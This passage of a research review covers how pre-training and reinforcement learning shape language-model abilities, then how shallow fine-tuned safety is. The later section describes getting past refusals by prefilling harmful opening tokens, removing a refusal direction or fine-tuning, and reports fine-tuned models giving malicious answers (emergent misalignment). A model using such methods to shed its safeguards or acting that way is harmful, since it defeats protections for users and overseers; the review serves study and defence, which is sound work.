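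When the second setting made up none or 0.1% of pre-training, RL failed to extend the model's skill to it. At 1%, RL worked on 20-operation problems in the second setting, although pre-training included no long problems there. So the early data could be sparse and simple, as long as it covered the basic steps. This is much less demanding than giving a fifth of pre-training to reasoning. But everything else in these models' training was arithmetic too, and 1% of 10 billion tokens is still 100 million tokens.

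Zhang and colleagues also divided a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and RL. The two together beat RL alone by 10.8% on problems much longer than those seen in pre-training. Using most of the compute for mid-training worked best on problems only slightly longer than those in pre-training, while more RL helped on the hardest problems.

### Rewarding useful thoughts before post-training

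Another way to introduce reasoning early is to change the training objective rather than the text. In ordinary pre-training, a model makes predictions without reasoning first. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the model reasons before each prediction and gets a reward if the prediction is correct. The method uses RL, but the text itself provides the correct answers.

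Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, replaced this right-or-wrong reward with a graded one. The model reads part of a document, writes a short thought and then predicts the next token. Its reward is:

reward = log p(next token | text and thought) − log p(next token | text alone)

A slowly updated copy of the same model supplies the second probability. If the copy gives the right token a probability of 10% and the model gives it 30% after writing a thought, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. A thought that makes the prediction worse gets a negative reward. The model writes several thoughts at each chosen position, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. Keeping the copy slightly behind makes it harder for the model to earn rewards by getting worse at predicting without a thought.

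The researchers applied this to Qwen3-1.7B, a finished base model, using 1 billion tokens of text and one randomly chosen position in each document. As a control, they trained another copy on the same text in the ordinary way. They then gave both copies and the original the same SFT and RL.

| Model | Average before post-training | Average after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Original base model | 30.3 | 39.3 |
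| Ordinary further pre-training | 30.9 | 39.9 |
| Rewarded thoughts | 36.0 | 42.5 |

Hatamizadeh and colleagues say that the gains compound with post-training, but the lead over ordinary further pre-training fell from 5.2 points before post-training to 2.6 after it. Much of the initial lead came from science questions, partly because ordinary further pre-training lowered the MMLU score from 50.1 to 42.0. In mathematics the lead was only 1.0 point before post-training and 1.4 after it. Generating thoughts also takes far more computing than ordinary further pre-training, but Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that the lead remains when the ordinary method trains on 35 times as much data to make up for this.

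They also tested a model with 12 billion parameters, and its average rose from 42.8 to 61.3. After post-training, it led the original by about 5 points in mathematics and 6 in science. The reported results don't compare this model with a copy given ordinary further pre-training, so some of the gain may come from the extra training itself. In both models, post-training recovered much, but not all, of what the new objective had added. Both models were already finished when the method began, so these results concern the end of pre-training and can't show that a model should learn to think from its first tokens.

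Other researchers have proposed different versions of the idea. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes a mid-training stage in which one model inserts written thoughts into ordinary documents, a second learns to do the same, and RL then improves the second model's thoughts using another model as judge. *From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026) criticises rewards based on the next token because a document contains only one continuation, and matching it is a weak test of sound reasoning, since a thought can make the next word easier to guess without being correct. It instead proposes rewarding success on tasks with checkable answers, which brings the method closer to the RL that developers already use in post-training.

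## Can reinforcement learning add abilities that pre-training did not supply?

The OctoThinker experiments on Llama and Qwen suggest that RL does little for a base model whose attempts rarely earn a reward. They don't show whether RL can ever give a model an ability it lacked, rather than bring out one it already had.

### What repeated attempts reveal

The usual way to tell the two apart is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

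pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 128 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 28% | 92% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 12% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.3% | 9.5% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A base model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. If RL raises the chance per attempt to 60%, the first-attempt score rises thirtyfold, but the best-of-128 score rises by only 8 points. That pattern suggests that RL elicited an ability the model already had. If the base model's chance is exactly zero, more attempts never help, and a trained model that solves the problem must have gained a new ability.

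No experiment can confirm that a model's chance of solving a problem is exactly zero. A model with a 0.01% chance per attempt will fail all 128 attempts almost 99% of the time, so a pass@128 of zero does not rule out a small chance of success. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, therefore asks only whether successes are common enough to appear within a practical number of training attempts.

Reinforcement learning can make a model more reliable while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. An average benchmark score doesn't show this narrowing because it combines the model's chances of success on different problems. Suppose a base model solves one problem 40% of the time and another 5% of the time. Its average success rate is 22.5% with one attempt per problem and about 98% with 64 attempts, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If training raises the chance on the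 first problem to 90% and cuts the chance on the second to zero, the one-attempt average doubles to 45%, but the 64-attempt average falls to 50%.

### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by RL on problems with checkable answers. The RL-trained models did much better on a first attempt, but their lead often disappeared as the number of attempts grew, and some base models overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what RL can achieve.

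Luck could explain part of the catching up. Sixteen random guesses at a four-option question will include the right answer 99% of the time. Even when the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, 128 random guesses will include it about 12% of the time. To guard against this, Yue and colleagues checked whether the reasoning behind some of the base models' correct answers was valid.

A practitioners' report from November 2026 describes a milder version of the same trade-off. RL raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points and lowered best-of-64 accuracy, which counts a problem as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeds, by about three.

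Such results are unsurprising given how RL works. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model makes a group of attempts at each prompt, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If one attempt in 16 succeeds and earns a reward of 1, the average is 0.0625. Training then makes the successful attempt more likely, with a weight of about 0.94, and each failed attempt less likely, with a weight of about 0.06, before any rescaling. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that prompt. With a plain pass/fail reward, RL can therefore reinforce a success only after the model has produced one.

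The effect of RL also depends on what pre-training has made likely. Qu describes experiments in *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) in which the researchers controlled the mixture of pre-training data. RL concentrated the models' output on patterns that pre-training had established, so it amplified different behaviour when the mixture was different.

RL is still important because a user benefits from 128 attempts only if something can pick out the correct one. A programmer with a good set of automatic tests can do that easily, but someone asking for medical advice can't. If RL raises a model's chance of answering correctly from 2% to 60%, the average number of attempts needed to get one right answer falls from 50 to fewer than two.

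### Problems that the base model never solves

The strongest evidence against Yue and colleagues' conclusion comes from problems on which the starting model fails every time. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, based some of these problems on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured pattern on their tapes. They turned the game into a small programming language with two kinds of working part and wrote new puzzles for it, so neither the language nor the puzzles could have appeared in pre-training data. In the puzzle family they studied most closely, the model had to write a program that accepts a tape only if it contains a particular sequence of colours.

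The starting model was a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that Alibaba had already post-trained. It solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts. After RL on 742 of the puzzles, it solved all of them in testing.

Ordinary pass/fail RL failed because no attempt ever succeeded. Sun and colleagues began with partial credit, rewarding each program for the share of test cases it passed. The model improved at first but stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. They then switched to a pass/fail reward. The model still solved under 1% of the puzzles for about 450 more steps, and then its success rate climbed abruptly to nearly 100%. Each step included 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles, or 768 attempts. Even at one success in 10,000, the model would have produced a complete solution about every 13 steps, so RL needs very few successes to start from.

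This is good evidence that RL can take a model well beyond what repeated sampling would have found, but weaker evidence that the ability was entirely new. If the starting model failed 128 times on each of the 100 test puzzles, those 12,800 failures rule out an average success rate above roughly 0.02% but not a smaller one. The partial credit also gave the model information that a pass/fail reward doesn't contain. All the puzzles came from one family, so the model may have found a single method that works for all of them.

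Sun and colleagues' tests of transfer suggest that the new skills were fairly narrow. They trained models to write programs that simulate a bouncing ball. The models handled somewhat harder versions and combinations of skills they had practised separately, such as a rotating object inside a rotating container, but did badly when the test needed a qualitatively different solution.

Longer RL training may also extend what a model can do. Sun and colleagues cite *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025), in which prolonged RL improved results on letter puzzles that the base model did poorly on. They caution that such evidence often comes from large, varied training sets, which make it hard to trace where a new ability came from. They avoid this problem by using a single family of invented puzzles.

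Researchers trained a search agent, which looks things up before answering, and reported that it did better with two attempts than its base model did with 16. This is a large gain, but elicitation could explain it. If the base model had a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, training would need to raise that chance to about 34% for two attempts to beat 16. But the base model would almost certainly solve the same problem within 128 attempts, so a comparison that stops at 16 can't show that it lacked the ability.

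### Joining skills the model already has

RL could also create an ability by combining existing ones. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught models individual functions but withheld every example that applied one function to the result of another. RL then taught the models to combine the functions, and this skill carried over to new settings. The ability was new in the sense that the models had never seen the functions combined, though they already knew each one.

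Qu used the same idea to test when RL works. Operation F moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and operation G adds 3 to the first digit, ignoring any carry. F turns 48213 into 82134, and G then turns that into 12134. Each test problem was a chain of two to four operations that included both F and G, and the model earned a reward only if every step was correct.

Qu first used SFT to give models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters different combinations of these skills, then put each of them through the same RL. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B, in per cent:

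| SFT before RL | First attempt, before RL | Best of 64, before RL | First attempt, after RL | Best of 64, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F only, then 300 mixed chains | 0.3 | 3.3 | 17.2 | 37.6 |
| F and G separately | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F and G, then 100 mixed chains | 6.4 | 18.0 | 45.2 | 48.2 |
| F and G, then 300 mixed chains | 75.1 | 89.3 | 98.8 | 100 |

The model that had learned F and G separately performed each one perfectly but never completed a chain, and RL did not help. A hundred worked chains were enough to change that. After RL, that model's first attempt beat its best of 64 from before RL by a wide margin, so RL did more than make the model repeat its common successes more often. The improvement had limits, since the trained model solved some problems nearly every time and almost never solved the rest. Giving it 64 attempts instead of one raised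 its score by only 3 points.

A second model, Gemma-3-1B, also learned F and G separately and solved none of the test problems before RL, but RL raised its first-attempt score to 48%, averaged over three runs. Qu examined the training records and found that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. These few successes in 128,000 attempts were apparently enough for RL to improve the model.

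Qu uses these results to distinguish three situations. If a model can do every step and sometimes solves the whole problem, RL makes those successes more frequent, which Qu calls amplification. If it can do every step but almost never solves the whole problem, the task is composition-limited, and RL may need help from worked examples, partial rewards or easier starting problems. If it can't do some of the steps at all, the task is acquisition-limited, and developers should teach those steps through mid-training or SFT before using RL.

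The experiment supports one part of this scheme better than the other. Models that learned F alone and then saw 300 mixed chains still failed almost every time at G by itself. Yet they used G correctly inside some chains, and RL raised their first-attempt scores to between 17% and 40%. So a test of separate skills can miss an ability that the model has only in context. Qu accepts that the results don't yet show that measuring separate skills predicts more than counting complete solutions does.

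In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that RL creates new combinations of skills only if the model has already mastered the individual skills. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on invented biographies. A typical question asked for the occupation of the business partner of a company's chief editor. The prompt named the editor, but the model had to recall the partner and the partner's occupation from the biographies. The two individual skills were answering questions from memory and answering them from a passage in the prompt.

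They compared two kinds of SFT, one on the two part-skills separately and one on the combined task. The figures are accuracy on the combined task before any RL, in per cent:

| SFT data | Patterns seen in training | New combinations of practised relations | Relations never practised |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two part-skills separately | 35.2 | 28.2 | 24.1 |
| The combined task | 90.3 | 76.3 | 18.4 |

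RL on the combined task then greatly improved the model that had learned the part-skills but barely changed the model that had practised the combined task. On relations neither had practised, the part-skills model did better however the researchers divided the combined data between SFT and RL. On familiar patterns, the combined-task model did slightly better when more than 70% of that data went to SFT. A model that had learned only one of the part-skills didn't generalise well after RL.

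The second model may have failed to improve because it already answered about 90% of familiar questions correctly. GRPO learns nothing from a prompt when all the attempts succeed or all fail, so RL probably had little to learn from. Also, "never practised" means only that the model had no training questions about the relation. It would know from pre-training what an advisor is, but had never used the word in a question of this type.

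Cheng and colleagues taught the biographies and both part-skills in SFT rather than in pre-training, and Qu did the same with F and G. So RL can build on skills that developers add after pre-training, at least in models this small. The models' general language ability did come from pre-training, though, and neither experiment tested whether the skills added in SFT last.

The arithmetic experiments by Zhang, Neubig and Yue fit this account. RL extended a skill to a setting that had made up just 1% of pre-training, but pre-training had also included long problems in the main setting. The model had therefore already been trained on long chains of operations and on the vocabulary of the second setting, and RL only had to combine them. Zhang and colleagues describe the best targets for RL as problems near the edge of what the model can already do.

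Differences in training just before RL may explain some of the disagreement. Qu cites *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), in which Bansal and colleagues applied RL directly to models partway through pre-training. This improved both the models' first attempts and their best of many attempts, whereas SFT followed by RL mostly made the models more consistent. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), Kang and colleagues found that models with higher scores after SFT could end up worse after identical RL. A model's success over many attempts better predicted its performance after RL. Some of the narrowing that researchers attribute to RL may therefore come from the SFT before it.

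RL may also improve some of the abilities needed for mathematics more than others. *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (Qin et al., 2025) divided mathematical problem solving into planning, execution and checking. It found that RL mostly made models more reliable at carrying out solutions to problems they already had an approach for, while poor planning still limited them on unfamiliar problems. Like the bouncing-ball results, this suggests that RL extends a model's existing methods more easily than it produces new kinds of methods.

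### The largest models

The controlled experiments by Sun, Qu, Cheng and their colleagues used models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. Evidence about much larger models comes mainly from what their developers choose to publish. In November 2026, OpenAI released the pre-training losses of its base models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI measures the loss on code from its own projects that it has kept out of training. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI's "log-perplexity" is the same average loss that models minimise in pre-training.

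If a model has a loss of L, the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave the correct next tokens is e^(−L). GPT-3.5's loss of about 0.99 corresponds to 37%, and GPT-4's loss of about 0.91 to 40%. OpenAI says that its models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, or 47%. Small changes in loss can therefore accompany large changes in what a model can do.

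OpenAI treats pre-training as the source of these abilities and describes RL, fine-tuning and prompting as ways to elicit them. The essay gives the example of GPT-4, which could already use written reasoning productively. This led OpenAI to develop the ability further in its later reasoning models.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The public index, as the research group that makes it explains in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, works somewhat like a chess rating. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, so it can put results from many different tests on one scale. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures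 behind the comparison:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 started from almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model than GPT-4o but scored only 10 points higher. Anthropic's models follow the same pattern with smaller gains. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

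The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 is the closest thing to a natural experiment on models of their size, and it shows that much of a leading model's performance comes from what happens after pre-training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of the gap between the two models to RL. But part of the gap also comes from o3 reasoning at length before it answers, which uses far more computing on each problem.

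The comparison can't show whether RL created abilities or elicited them. The index measures how well a model usually does, which is closer to pass@1 than to pass@128. GPT-4o's base model might have matched some of o3's successes with hundreds of attempts, but the index scores would be the same whether or not it could. Both laboratories' figures fit the composition account as well as they fit elicitation as OpenAI describes it.

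Two base models with equal losses aren't necessarily equally ready for RL either. Qu cites *The Coverage Principle* (Chen et al., 2025), which finds that the success of later training depends on how much probability a base model gives to good answers, and that loss alone doesn't measure this. The Llama experiments support this, since extra mid-training improved results after RL without raising the base model's scores. Adding worked reasoning to mid-training could greatly change what RL can achieve while hardly changing the loss on a set of company code.

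OpenAI's losses also changed surprisingly little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, according to the blogger thezvi's reading of the published chart in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. GPT-4.5 was the exception. The post concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Capability scores rose faster over much of the same period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index has grown nearly twice as fast since April 2024, and notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on RL.

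A change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens may exaggerate the flat stretch and hide some real improvement in pre-training. GPT-4o used a new tokenizer with a larger vocabulary, and thezvi reports a concern that the chart doesn't correct for it. Larger vocabularies generally divide a text into fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If the new tokenizer divided the code into 5% fewer tokens, the loss per token of a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would rise from 0.91 to 0.96. Measuring the loss per byte of text would avoid the problem, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested doing so for comparisons between laboratories.

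The set of code OpenAI used is also small, and OpenAI lists several weaknesses of the measure. Loss doesn't correspond directly to any useful task, and nobody knows how low it can go, because some of the code is inherently unpredictable. Most importantly for a comparison with RL, written reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss.

Pachocki wants laboratories to agree on limits to AI development based partly on loss. Kaplan objects mainly to this proposal, because developers could change their training in ways that make the loss look worse without making the model weaker, or respond to a cap on pre-training by doing more RL. According to Faisal, Kaplan's summary is that loss "tends to give a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A good base model should do at least moderately well, but a mediocre one may become much more capable with enough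 post-training.

Pre-training has been contributing more again since early 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. Pre-training loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to AI doing some of the research.

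The break may reflect OpenAI's circumstances more than the limits of pre-training. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power in quick succession. If that is right, the long flat stretch does not show that pre-training had run out of gains, and the large share of progress that came from post-training in those years resulted partly from OpenAI's difficulties.

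The faster fall in loss hasn't produced an equally sharp break in the main capability indexes. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's researchers have suggested models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. A model could then get much better at predicting the next token without a matching gain on tasks where it can write out its reasoning first. This is only a hypothesis, but it suggests that better pre-training and longer reasoning can partly substitute for each other. A gain from RL that looks like a new ability in one model may be something a stronger base model can do with little reasoning.

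## Is safety behaviour that is only fine-tuned shallow?

Refusing harmful requests is a disposition that most developers teach after pre-training. They fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, then use preference tuning or RL to favour safe answers. Pre-training has usually already given the model much of the knowledge that developers want it to withhold. Safety training has to change what the model does with that knowledge, but it can seem to succeed while changing very little.

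### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the chat versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B with their base models on 330 harmful requests. The Llama chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the Gemma chat model opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

They then measured how much the chat and base models' predictions differed at each position in a harmful answer. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat models continued it much as the base models would. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

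p(harmful answer) = p(first token) × p(the rest, given the first token)

Suppose these two factors are 0.9 and 0.5 in the base model, so the answer has a 45% chance. If safety training cuts the first factor to 0.0001 and leaves the second alone, the chance drops to 0.005%. But anything that gets the model past its first token raises the chance to 50%. In the experiments, when an answer already began with five harmful tokens, the Llama chat model went on to produce harmful content in 42% of cases. With 40 harmful tokens, it did so in 57%.

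Base models learn in pre-training that text beginning with a refusal rarely goes on to comply, so safety training needs to teach only the opening. The Llama base model answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully, but only 2.1% when its answer began with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening cut Gemma's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%.

Ordinary safety training teaches a model little beyond opening with a refusal. People who write example answers almost never start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In RL, a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces the harmful continuations that would lower its reward.

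### Refusal inside the network

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average internal activity on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. The result is a direction, a pattern of activity that can be stronger or weaker. When they removed this pattern, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

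Permanently removing the direction had little effect on the models' other abilities. On a standard test, it raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen 72B carried out from 8.5% to 78%. For Llama-2 70B, the share rose only from 0% to 4.4% when the model had its default system prompt, which gives it standing instructions that include safety guidelines. Without that prompt, the share after removal was 62.9%, so something besides this direction could also support refusal in Llama-2.

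Later work has complicated the idea of a single refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests and of tasks the model can't do. Each kind had its own direction, but strengthening any of them produced a similar trade-off between refusing and refusing too much. *Minionese* (2026) describes a 2025 study that found separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing. A model could comply with a request while still representing it as harmful, which suggests that refusal can fail even when the model keeps the knowledge behind it.

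### What harmless fine-tuning does

The most practical worry is that a customer might accidentally weaken a model's safety by fine-tuning it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two chat models on ordinary instructions and answers that included no harmful content or refusals. They measured the attack success rate, here the share of harmful requests that a model carried out, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The LoRA runs trained only a small add-on to each model.

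| Model and method | Attack success before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | MMLU before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 74.3 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 74.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |

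Guo and colleagues emphasise that safety collapsed while other abilities declined only mildly, but this understates the damage to Llama when all its weights were trained. Its MMLU score fell by almost 14 percentage points after 100 examples, and after 5,000 it was close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the training was damaging the model in general. Llama's LoRA run on 5,000 examples is better evidence that refusal is unusually fragile, because attack success rose by 39 points while MMLU fell by only 3. On Qwen, LoRA did little harm to refusal or MMLU.

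Training settings explain much of the damage to safety. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-2 chat model on summaries of conversations, the success rate of attacks on it rose from 1.5% to 23.4%, with nearly all of the rise in the first ten updates. Chat models tend to begin ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the new examples started directly with the summary. The first updates were therefore large and mostly changed the model's predictions for the opening tokens, which refusals also depend on.

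Raising the learning rate gradually over those ten updates, known as a warm-up, held the attack success rate to 3.8% without reducing the quality of the summaries. When the model was learning to write database queries, a warm-up lowered the attack success rate from 15.4% to 3.3%. Gemma, trained at a quarter of Llama's learning rate, had an attack success rate of at most 2.9% after training on harmless data. After training on deliberately harmful data, however, Llama's attack success rate was about 89% with or without a warm-up.

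Most of the evidence on erosion comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One exception is an earlier experiment, cited in *LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), in which fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data also weakened the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Safety is also easy to restore. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, 10 safety examples returned the attack success rate to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting one Llama model's answers with a refusal phrase cut its attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without any retraining. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still recognises harm after fine-tuning, which breaks only the link between that recognition and refusal. This is similar to Jain and colleagues' wrapper result.

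The refusal phrase is weak evidence that anything from safety training survived, because the Llama-2 base model, which had no safety training, behaved the same way. Copying the final layer's state from the safe model into the damaged one restored 97% of the preference for refusal, but this is also weak evidence, because that state almost completely determines the next token. The quick recovery from 10 examples is more persuasive, though the knowledge that made it quick may have come from pre-training.

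### Is the stage to blame?

Some researchers, including Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Safe Data*, teach safety earlier because they fear it will stay shallow if taught only after pre-training. But the experiments above had no early-trained group, so they can't show that timing caused the fragility. Several studies have made safety deeper or more durable without changing when it is taught.

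Qi and colleagues did so by fine-tuning the finished Llama-2 chat model on ordinary instructions and 256 examples in which the answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. When an answer began with 40 harmful tokens, the model then continued harmfully in 4.5% of cases instead of 57%. Its safety also held up better under further fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on conversation summaries without a warm-up, attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time instead of 23.4%, though deliberately harmful fine-tuning still raised the rate to 55.2%. The model did slightly worse on a test of general helpfulness, winning 49.5% of comparisons instead of 51.8%.

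They also changed the objective for later fine-tuning, to keep the opening tokens close to what the safe model would have predicted. The new objective multiplies each token's usual gradient by a weight:

weight = 2σ(β × (log p_safe − log p_now))

Here p_safe is the probability that the safe model gave the token, p_now is the current probability, and σ is the logistic function. At first the two probabilities are equal, so the weight is 1. With β = 2, the weight drops to 0.4 once the token is twice as likely as it was, and to 0.02 once it is ten times as likely. With β = 0.1, the weight is still 0.89 when the token is ten times as likely.

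The experiments used β = 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. With a warm-up, these settings kept attack success at 4.6% after harmful fine-tuning, compared with 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. When the new task was school mathematics, they lowered accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%. Using β = 2 for every token was also safe, but accuracy fell to 2.1% because the model could hardly learn anything new. The method protects safety only if whoever does the later training agrees to use it.

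Changing the preference tuning procedure can also deepen its effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, in three models, a staged version of preference tuning suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers about three times as strongly as the standard version. The gain persisted between the 20th and 100th tokens of the answer, where the effect of ordinary safety training has usually faded.

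The amount of safety data matters too. Perin and colleagues applied preference tuning to the Llama-2-7B base model with between 22,500 and 65,600 examples, then fine-tuned each version on school mathematics. With the fewest examples, attack success after the mathematics was 33%, and with the most it was 15%. Elsewhere they report 47% and 11% for what seems to be the same comparison, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Other later training, and a second model, gave a less consistent picture:

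| Model | Later fine-tuning | Attack success with 22,500 safety examples | With 65,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | School mathematics | 47% | 11% |
| Llama-2-7B | General instructions | 69% | 32% |
| Llama-2-7B | Deliberately hostile | 69.3% | 84.3% |
| Mistral-7B | School mathematics | 12% | 22% |
| Mistral-7B | General instructions | 80% | 69% |
| Mistral-7B | Deliberately hostile | 48.3% | 36.6% |

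Safety was more durable with more safety data in four of the six rows. The mathematics figures come from 100 test requests each, so the rise for Mistral could be chance. More examples also meant more training steps, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Guo and colleagues found a smaller benefit when they increased safety examples from 256 to 10,000. After training on 100 harmless examples, attack success with the larger safety set was 59.6% for Llama and 67.5% for Qwen, compared with 85.7% and 72.4% with the smaller set.

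Perin and colleagues' main proposal needs no extra data or training. They subtracted the base model's weights from the safe model's weights to find what safety training had changed. They then took the six strongest directions in each block of this change and made the change along them 2.25 times as large. With this adjustment, attacks on the Llama model succeeded 7% of the time instead of 52% after fine-tuning on one set of general instructions, and 9% instead of 63% after one kind of harmful fine-tuning. Accuracy on mathematics fell by only 0.6 points. Pushing the weights further made some models produce nonsense, and the adjustment made one hostile attack more successful on the Llama model trained with less safety data.

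This result fits the definition of shallow safety behaviour as resting on a small change to the model. If a larger change in the same directions survives better, part of the problem is how far ordinary safety training moves the weights. That distance depends on the length and settings of the training as well as on when it happens. Replaying safety examples also helped in the same study. When they made up 2.5% of the later data, attack success stayed between 0% and 4% after harmless fine-tuning.

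### Narrow training with broad effects

Late training can also change a model's behaviour far beyond the training examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, an effect called emergent misalignment. The rate of such answers was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). The effect mostly disappeared when the same code was presented as being for a security course.

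Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect at OpenAI when they fine-tuned models on wrong advice about subjects including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice led to slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. RL that rewarded wrong answers also caused misalignment in the reasoning model o3-mini. Because a reward is a number and contains far less information than a written answer, they suspected that training was bringing out something the model already represented.

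The effect also appears in models not made by OpenAI. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Most of the evidence on harmless fine-tuning comes from much smaller models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Emergent misalignment differs from a loss of refusals. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the two as separate failures. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues found that their misaligned models gave harmful answers to harmless questions, while their responses to harmful requests were largely unchanged.

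Much of the breadth seems to come from pre-training. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four open models before and after such fine-tuning and found that it had strengthened internal features associated with sarcasm, deception and manipulation. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to the features responsible, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activity before the narrow fine-tuning to partly predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would become.

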